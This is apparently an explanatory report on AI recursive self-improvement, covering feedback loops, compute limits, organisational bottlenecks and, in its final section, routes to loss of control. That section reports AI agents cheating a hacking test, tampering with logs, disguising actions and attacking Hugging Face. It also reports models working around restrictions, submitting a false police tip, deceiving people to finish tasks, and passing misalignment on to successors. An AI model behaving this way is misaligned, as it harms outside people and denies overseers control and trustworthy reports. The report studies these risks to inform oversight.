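| Software: AI improves algorithms and data | about 3 months to train a new model, less for post-training | about 50% | about 1 trillion times |
| Chip technology: AI designs better chips | many months to adapt factories and print new chips | about 65% | about 1 million times |
| Chip production: AI and robots build more chips | years to build new factories | about 80% | about 100,000 times with energy captured on Earth |

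Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The software figure is especially speculative. Forethought assumes that training the first AI system to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person's brain uses in learning, and that algorithms could eventually become ten million times more efficient than the brain. Nobody has shown that algorithms this efficient exist.

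Forethought considers the loops with the longest delays the most likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, compared with Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 doublings for software. Chip production could also grow because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, if they have the materials. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% with software and chip technology together, and 90% with all three loops.

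A weak software loop would therefore change the timing more than the outcome. Forethought describes one scenario in which software improves effective compute about a thousandfold before slowing down, and hardware later starts a second, more gradual acceleration. In another, software and chip technology never accelerate on their own, and progress speeds up only as robots build more factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests the other loops may take five to 20 years instead of a few months. They would also involve many more people and countries, because the machines and expertise for making advanced chips come from places such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan.

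### Building more compute

In reality, the stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. That is 3.3-fold growth each year. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress takes 17 months to become ten times as fast, and at this rate the stock of compute would grow more than fivefold in that time.

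This growth would raise the limit on research effort. When labour is plentiful and σ is 0.5, research effort is proportional to experiment compute, so 3.3 times as much compute would allow 3.3 times as much effort. But if companies also made their largest training runs 3.3 times as big, and useful experiments had to grow in proportion, they could run only as many experiments as before.

AI researchers would have little influence on the chip supply during those 17 months, because chip factories take years to build and most chips would come from plants already operating or under construction. A data centre also needs land, specialised memory and a grid connection, and local opposition can delay it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement lists the pace of chip manufacturing, grid expansion and links between chips as possible limits on progress.

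The investor Ben Pouladian, who owns shares in Nvidia and several other hardware companies, thinks these limits will hold for the next several years. Pouladian thinks the outcome depends on whether the cost of running AI falls faster than demand for it grows, and expects demand to grow faster, as it has at the frontier for a decade. But Pouladian also cites an industry test in which better software got 2.7 times as much work out of the same chips. A self-improvement loop that could repeat such gains would need fewer new power stations.

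### Combining the loops

The three loops could accelerate together even if each is too weak to accelerate alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model of the whole economy. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field helps research in others, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

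In a simple simulation based on recent trends, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. Output becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means very fast growth until the model no longer applies. If AI instead automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research would move the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware research.

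The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that enough AI work can always compensate for the tasks that only people can do. With a lower elasticity, the human tasks would limit overall progress and the boost from AI would fade. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important in practice. They show that explosive growth remains possible despite them if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but nobody can yet predict how quickly it will.

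Being just past the threshold would not mean an imminent explosion, because Davidson and colleagues say the process could then take many decades. Their six-year result leaves out task bottlenecks, and they say physical limits on building compute will also affect the speed of any acceleration in growth. The result shows that weak loops can reinforce one another, but it isn't a forecast for the 2030s.

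### Erdil's slower course

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, expects full automation much later than the companies do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while the other guest, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at more than 50%.

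Erdil's case rests mainly on the abilities that AI still lacks. Systems became very good at specialised tasks such as mathematics long before they could act competently over long periods in unfamiliar situations, and Erdil has argued that this broader ability is much harder to produce. If so, a data centre could contain millions of brilliant AI specialists that still could not run a chip company or build a power station. The case does not rest on low returns to research. A 2024 survey that Erdil wrote with Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found it possible that these returns were high enough for an explosion, though the evidence was mixed.

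Erdil's forecasts have shortened. In April 2025, he and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, was another three decades away. The 2040 forecast for full automation is about 15 years earlier, though the two milestones may not be quite the same. Even the slower course now includes a one-in-five chance of an explosion within a little over two years.

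The best answer to Erdil is that AI systems may not need these broader abilities to start the loop. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research will follow mathematics, where systems improved rapidly because computers could check their answers. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and thinks these systems could then produce the missing abilities, so that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had long argued that models are less productive because they cannot learn as people do. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) maintains this view, but Patel has changed position on how soon automated research might fix the problem.

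Mathematics is an imperfect guide to what automated researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, and a harder theorem doesn't require a bigger data centre. But a new way of training AI systems may look good in a small run and fail in a large one, and testing it at large scale can take thousands of chips running for weeks.

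## How slow organisations limit the loop

Even if an AI company had enough chips, its staff would still need time to hold meetings, review one another's work and approve changes. If AI writes a program in ten minutes and a person takes three days to approve it, the improvement takes about three days. Many people who doubt a fast intelligence explosion expect delays like this to determine how quickly AI improves.

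### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 days of work, and AI does 90 days' worth at 100 times human speed. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the job takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times as fast. If AI does 99 of the 100 days' work, the job takes 1.99 days and is about 50 times as fast.

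| Share of the work automated | AI 100 times as fast as people | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The overall speed-up depends mainly on how much work humans still do. At 90% automation, making the AI another ten times faster raises the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Halving the human work from ten days to five would instead raise it from 9.2 to about 17.

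The law has two limits when applied to a company. Its formula uses time, not tasks, so nobody can put Anthropic's figure of 26% of research led by Claude directly into it. It also assumes that the job stays the same, but a company often changes how it works once a step becomes much faster. Researchers who can test an idea in an hour may test twenty ideas where they used to debate one.

Human steps also set a minimum time between model generations. If every new model has to wait a week for decisions, the loop can run at most 52 times a year, which still allows very fast progress.

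### Where people still decide

People still carry out or control several steps in building a model:

- Researchers and managers set the direction, which includes choosing problems and giving up on failed approaches.
- Managers divide the chips between research teams, and between research and customers.
- Engineers review code before it enters the shared codebase.
- Senior staff approve large training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips for months.
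- Senior staff also decide whether a finished model is good enough and safe enough to release.

Delays slow a company more when they affect steps that are repeated often. A week of deliberation adds about 8% to a 12-week training run, which is worthwhile if it helps avoid wasting such an expensive run. But if every code change had to wait a week, the company's work would come to a halt. Companies therefore have most to gain from automating the frequent checks first. If training cycles shrank to a week, however, a week of deliberation over each one would halve the pace, and companies would face the same pressure to automate decisions that are now rare.

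### More code and ideas than people can handle

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic when its engineers began merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If reading time rises in proportion to the amount of code, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes would need a full eight-hour day.

The company responded by automating part of the review. According to Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it goes in. In a test on old code, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which staff had missed. But the test left out bugs that people catch and Claude would miss, so it gives no reason to drop the human reviewers.

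Employees working with the strongest models have also produced far more initiatives, tools and simulations than Anthropic can pursue. Somebody has to choose which are worth pursuing, and AI is still weakest at that part of research. Favaro and Clark suggest that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

The mismatch could get much worse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each frontier company's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. If 5,000 people supervised 500,000 AI workers, each person would be responsible for 100 of them and could read only a sample of their work.

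Some of the extra work also matters less than its size suggests. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's best work.

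### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much more research gets done when code output rises eightfold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, but his method shows what the eightfold figure does and does not imply.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as thinking and discussing results. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Researchers would spend all their time on the other work and get twice as much of it done, which would require only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, or that much of the new code is less valuable than the old code.

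In the simplest version of the model, research output is the square root of code times other work:

output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.83. The general version uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between code and other work. Kwa assumes researchers divide their hours to get the most research done.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Rise in researchers' output |
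|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer hardly changes, because the eightfold figure fits only certain combinations of coding speed and how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding extremely fast, which freed researchers to do other things. If code is a good substitute, AI made coding only about five times as fast, and researchers moved most of their hours to coding.

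This stability is partly luck, since it holds only for increases of around eightfold. For the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, the same equations give a rise in output of about 3.7 times if σ is 0.5 and about 12 times if σ is 2. The newer figure is therefore much less informative unless somebody also measures how researchers spend their time.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold, and the rise in output to about 2.1-fold. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that the real increase in code might be only 2.5-fold once low-value code is also excluded, which would reduce the rise in output to 1.6-fold.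 Kwa's own central estimate of the rise in output is about 2.5-fold.

More productive researchers do not speed up research by the same factor, because they share a limited supply of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make software progress only 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, they would need to be 3.5 times as productive. Eight times as much code therefore amounts to 2.5 times as much research labour, which produces 1.7 times as much progress. Both conversions depend on assumptions that only Anthropic's internal data could test.

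However, a company does not have to keep compute fixed. Tadepalli argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Quadrupling labour alone would double progress, but quadrupling research compute as well would quadruple it. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. On this account, management dealt with one bottleneck by moving resources, a response that a fixed formula like Amdahl's leaves out.

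### AI as normal technology

The best-developed case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan compares AI's eventual impact to that of the industrial revolution. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

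The framework treats technological change as a chain of separate processes. Scientists discover a principle, companies build products on it, and people and organisations slowly learn to use the products. Each process has its own pace, and speeding up the first need not speed up the last. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) applied this to software engineering, where coding agents spread early. He divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Building was originally about a third of the work, so by Amdahl's law, making it instantaneous would speed up the whole job by at most 1.5 times. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing.

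Narayanan's team also measured the unreliability that makes companies hesitate to hand work over to AI agents. One agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Another may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but the team's measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

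Narayanan says self-improvement deserves to be taken seriously, but that people use the term for very different achievements. At one extreme, a model proposes many small changes to its own design, a program tests them, and the company keeps those that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", an automated search for better settings that researchers have had for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas feed into AI systems. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most with speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure.

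In a short note in September 2026, after Anthropic published its 26% figure, Narayanan argued that delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and making faster progress are four different things, and that none of them amounts to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. He predicted that even automating everything people can specify as a task would bring no sudden break. People would remain a bottleneck because they would still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down.

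The note also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. People see output at once but can recognise progress only in retrospect, so they end up pursuing output. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled counts against part of this argument. Claude led only a quarter of the research at the time, so partial automation seems to have sped up progress more than Narayanan's software precedent would suggest. But a sceptic can fairly reply that a rising benchmark score is just the kind of visible output the paradox describes.

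### Speed in the laboratory and in the economy

Much of the disagreement disappears once the pace inside AI companies is separated from the pace elsewhere. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster model improvement from its wider effects, which depend on deployment and adoption. It also suggests that better models will remove fewer of the barriers to adoption than people often assume.

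Narayanan lists four barriers: unreliable AI, the difficulty of fitting it into existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. All four are weaker inside an AI company. Its engineers can change both the model and the tools around it, its staff hold the knowledge, and it needs no regulator's permission to let an agent edit its code. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in about fifteen months, while Narayanan expects the corresponding change in the wider economy to take decades.

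Faster AI research cannot shorten many of the delays outside the laboratories. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Anthropic notes that even in its own scenario of full self-improvement, more intelligence could not bring forward an election or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Even if the laboratories ran as fast as their chips allowed, these delays would still determine how quickly life changed for most people.

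Economists call a similar effect Baumol's cost disease. Suppose an economy divides its labour equally between farming and teaching, and farmers become five times as productive while teachers stay the same. If people still want meals and lessons in the same proportions, total output rises by only two thirds, and teaching absorbs 83% of all labour. As AI speeds up some kinds of work, a larger share of the economy's time and money likewise goes to the kinds it has not sped up.

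The loop could run quickly while hospitals, courts and building sites changed slowly. Such slow adoption would be good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, the main worry Narayanan's keynote addressed, but it would not show that AI systems had stopped improving one another, because they need few outside customers to do research. Slow adoption would affect the loop mostly through funding. AI companies pay for chips with revenue and investment, so if adoption disappointed investors for long enough, the laboratories would have fewer chips.

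Narayanan limits the framework in the same way, calling it correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and giving recursive self-improvement as the example. The framework is a theory of what happens while people remain part of the process. It gives reasons to expect them to remain for a long time, but it doesn't show that they must.

### Competition and the remaining human steps

Some delays are physical, such as the time a training run takes on a given set of chips. Others last only as long as people insist on doing a step themselves. If AI can review code well enough to satisfy a manager, the manager can remove the human reviewer the same day. An organisation that chooses to keep human reviewers today can drop them when a competitor pulls ahead.

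By Amdahl's law, the less of the work people still do, the more a company speeds up by handing the next piece to AI, so the temptation to remove people grows as fewer remain. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people, and a company hands over one more percentage point of the original work. If people still do 50% of it, the whole process speeds up by about 2%. If they do 10%, it speeds up by about 10%. If they do only the last 1%, handing that over roughly doubles the speed.

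Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a strong commercial incentive for AI companies to take people out of the loop, because the first to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic says it would be good to have the option of slowing down, but that one company pausing alone would mainly change who is in front. It also says a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A company that accepts this reasoning will find it hard to keep a slow human step that its competitors have dropped.

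Narayanan strongly disagrees with the premise of the race, at least between countries. He argues that no single laboratory milestone will deliver the economic benefits of AI, because they depend on years of adoption afterwards. If he is right, rushing to close the loop would gain a country less than its leaders hope. But leaders' beliefs about the benefits affect their decisions even when those beliefs are wrong, and several companies have said openly that they are aiming for recursive self-improvement.

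In Import AI (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic reluctantly concluded that there is at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. By this, Clark means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. If the estimate is even roughly right, AI's limited judgment, which now keeps people in the process, may do so for only a few more years.

Companies have their own reasons to keep some human checks, since a failed training run wastes months of scarce computing and a bad release can drive away customers. They have less reason to keep checks that mostly benefit other people. OpenAI has said of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", a statement that Narayanan welcomes. This is one competitor's promise, and its wording leaves open who decides when the condition has been met.

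### Slow to notice

Slowness also affects the people who are supposed to catch problems. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A threshold like this is useful only if somebody notices in time that it has been crossed.

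In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Brinsa, a confidential version of the report was less certain. Its best guess was a speedup of slightly under 2x, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private indicators.

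On 5 November, METR published its view that models dating from 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by that date. In the same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic already had. METR's review came sixteen weeks after the date of the models. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months.

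The delay did no obvious harm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It happened because measuring the pace of research takes months of data and outside reviewers have to negotiate access and redactions, not because anyone was careless. Even specialists misjudged the trend. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The problem is that such a review takes about as long however fast the models are improving.

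Organisations also have to fix a problem after they notice it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, the AI model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, which the organisations running that software then had to repair at their own, slower speed. Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has since moved from finding such flaws to repairing them.

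People inside an AI company can lose track of work they are formally in charge of. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A manager in that position could still stop the work, but would have trouble telling whether there was a reason to stop it.

### When delay protects control

Organisational slowness helps people keep control of AI systems when the systems have to wait for them. If a training run cannot start without a signature, the signatories have time to ask questions, and their slowness only delays the company. For the same reason, Narayanan calls the human bottleneck a good thing and essential for remaining in control. He asks for enough points in the whole process at which people can step in, rather than a person at every task, and for investment in helping them understand what they are looking at.

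Slow oversight weakens control when the systems keep working while people catch up, as they do during quarterly risk reporting, outside reviews and the passage of new legislation. Suppose a company takes four months to discover and correct a fault in how it trains its models. If it produces a new model every six months, it will usually correct the fault before the next one. If it produces one every month, it will train four more generations with the faulty process before correcting it, and may have used each to build the next.

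A human review step can stop limiting the loop without anyone deciding that it should. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, either the code waits for review, and the reviewers still limit the loop, or each change gets an eighth of the attention. In the second case, a person still approves every change but no longer slows anything down, and probably catches far fewer problems.

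Human slowness is therefore a weaker limit on the loop than the supply of chips. It holds today mainly because AI still lacks the judgment to replace the people, and later it would hold only where companies or governments decided to keep it. A company that keeps a slow check on its own falls behind its competitors, but a rule that binds every company removes most of that disadvantage. Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, but still considers regulating the closed loop more important and practical than limiting computing power.

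## How automated research could lead to loss of control

AI systems could do all of a company's research (development autonomy) without gaining autonomy from authority. For the company to lose control, something else has to go wrong, and there are four main ways it could:

- People lose the chance and the skill to find faults.
- Misalignment passes from one generation of AI systems to the next and grows.
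- AI systems act outside the environment that people assigned to them.
- People keep formal authority but depend on AI advice that they cannot check.

AI systems' escapes from their assigned environments make the news, as happened several times in 2026. The other three routes to loss of control would be harder to notice, because they could happen in a company whose systems never left their permitted machines.

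### Losing the chance and the skill to find faults

Researchers find many faults while doing something else. An engineer who is fixing a slow training run may notice that the model is learning from the wrong files. If an AI agent fixes the run instead, the engineer immediately loses that chance to notice the fault. Researchers' skills fade more slowly, as they stop practising, but take longer to rebuild. Chan and colleagues expect automation to reduce both these chances and researchers' skills, and add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

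Some of Anthropic's staff described the early stages in the company's June essay. One had written no code for about five months. Another missed the small favours colleagues used to do for one another, such as helping get a script running, because each had created "a little mutual awareness". Those favours also meant a second person looked at the work. These are anecdotes from one company, and an engineer who no longer writes code may still review it well, at least for some years.

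Control can weaken in this way even if no system is misaligned. An ordinary mistake in how a company trains its models is enough, if automatic tests miss it and nobody understands the process well enough to find it. People could still switch the systems off but could no longer reliably correct them.

Transcripts of what AI models do are already too long for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

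Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that the search worked. But Anthropic has to trust Claude's review of Claude's own conduct. Anthropic also discovered the gap in its earlier search only because it was preparing material for an outside evaluator.

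### Misalignment that passes to the next generation

An AI system that does research can influence its successor by writing the training data, building the tests, grading the answers, or recommending which version to keep. If it prefers answers that look good over answers that are true, it can pass on that preference through any of these tasks. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer from the news site Axios, mentions research in which some unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data.

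Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. This could happen through sabotage or by accident. A fault in one model is enough if it can pass to the next model and checks fail to remove it.

The fault grows only if training also rewards it. Reward hacking can cause this, because the company keeps the model that scores highest. Scribner describes a broader version, a kind of digital natural selection in which the self-copying systems best at acquiring compute and money grow fastest.

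A toy calculation shows how small losses add up. Suppose developers want their models to be honest about failed experiments, and each generation keeps this trait with probability 0.99. The probability that the trait survives 20 generations is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so there is almost a one-in-five chance of losing it. Now suppose that checks catch nine failures in ten, and the company repairs every failure it catches. The chance of a loss in each generation falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the trait survives with probability

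0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

Twenty generations would take ten years if each took six months, but less than two years if each took a month.

The 0.99 is only an illustration. Both results also assume that the risk in one generation does not depend on what happened in the others, and that each check misses failures at random. Neither assumption is safe, because successive models share code, data and tests, and a flaw in any of these puts all the models at risk. The risk may also rise over time, as models become harder to understand and old tests cover less of what they can do. The table shows how much this matters.

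| Chance of losing the trait | Survives 20 generations without checks | Survives if checks catch nine failures in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in every generation | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1% in the first generation, rising by one point each time to 20% | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 10% in every generation if the training process is flawed, 0% if it is sound; one process in ten is flawed | 0.91 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the average risk per generation is still 1% and the trait survives more often than in the first row, but only companies with a flawed process are at risk. Without checks, such a company has only a 12% chance of keeping the trait, and it may not know that its process is flawed.

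Checks that miss the same faults as the models are a bigger problem. If the checker is an AI model from the same line of models, it may have the same fault and miss it every time. In the first row, if the checks stopped catching anything after the tenth generation, the trait's chance of survival would fall from 0.98 to about 0.90.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every missed failure as permanent. A later check might catch the failure, and the company could then go back to an older model. If the checks were independent, one of them would usually catch it within a generation or two. If they shared a blind spot, the later checks would miss it too.

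Evidence about real systems covers only parts of this process. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. A system that acted this way while building its successor could pass on its own faults. The closest evidence that such faults could grow comes from *SAHOO*, the workshop paper on models that get better at code while becoming less truthful. Neither source shows a fault growing over 20 generations of frontier models, and people still choose and test each new model.

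### Acting outside the assigned environment

An AI system can overstep its limits only if it has a tendency to do so, it has the necessary access, and there is a lapse by the people in charge. For a lasting escape, it must also keep running after the company tries to shut it down, which requires computers that the company does not control and enough skill to stay hidden or resist.

The most serious known case is the attack by OpenAI agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and formed large teams. According to Cotra's figures, quoted in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026),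 the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack.

The agents were trying to pass a test of their hacking ability. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had worked out a universal way to cheat, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained disguised actions. These seemed to be small and fairly obvious trials, but Cotra notes that better disguises would have been harder to find.

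Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. She thought the incident was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. This is one investigator's judgment, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. The investigation focused on one week and left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

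The attack shows that separate agents can organise against their developer's intentions on a large scale, but not that they could stay free, since the escape was temporary. In a closed loop, the same cheating could do more damage because test results would help decide which model became the next researcher. Escaping the test environment would then also be a way for misalignment to spread.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, which Moody describes, the model tried to trick people into accepting malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards used in general-release models were off. The runs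 are therefore evidence of a tendency to overstep, but they provide little evidence about whether the model could have broken out of a closed environment.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour, some of it on websites run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

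In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban filling in forms. The instructions were therefore partly at fault, although a sensible person would have known not to invent evidence without being told.

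CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not mislead an investigation. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

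The case shows that even a harmless-looking task can lead to an unwanted action in the outside world, and that a company may take months to find out. An action can go unnoticed because nobody is looking for it, so the delay doesn't show that Claude could have evaded a determined search.

### How robust an escape could be

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

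METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have made a large rogue deployment "highly robust", meaning they could not have hidden it from an active company investigation or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could do days or weeks of engineering work where progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

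METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR's assessment is the best outside evidence on the subject, but it describes the models of February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, and the Hugging Face attack came less than four months after the assessment ended. Companies also took part voluntarily and could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information. METR says its need for good working relations influenced some of its judgments, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

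METR's definition of a rogue deployment leaves out much of what could go wrong in a closed loop. An agent that does its assigned work on its assigned machines but slants its successor's training data does not count, because people know it is running and have allowed it to run. The conclusion therefore applies mainly to escape, and much less to inherited misalignment or bad advice.

### Authority that rests on AI advice

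People could lose effective control even if every AI system stayed within its permissions. This would happen if decisions about the next model became too complex to follow without AI help, nobody could check that help independently, and the help was wrong about something important. A mistake that nobody could detect would be enough, without any deliberate deception by the systems.

Kelsey Piper (2026), a journalist at The Argument, argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the developers intend to put themselves in roughly this position. She points out that OpenAI and Anthropic openly describe handing AI development to AI. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. Piper thinks the public doesn't know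 about this plan and would try to stop it if it did.

Piper imagines a future head of research who is still reading an AI-written report on the next generation of models when another arrives. According to the AI-written summary, two years of work now takes two weeks. Nobody could keep up with reports at that pace, so people would have to rely on more AI systems to identify the ones that mattered.

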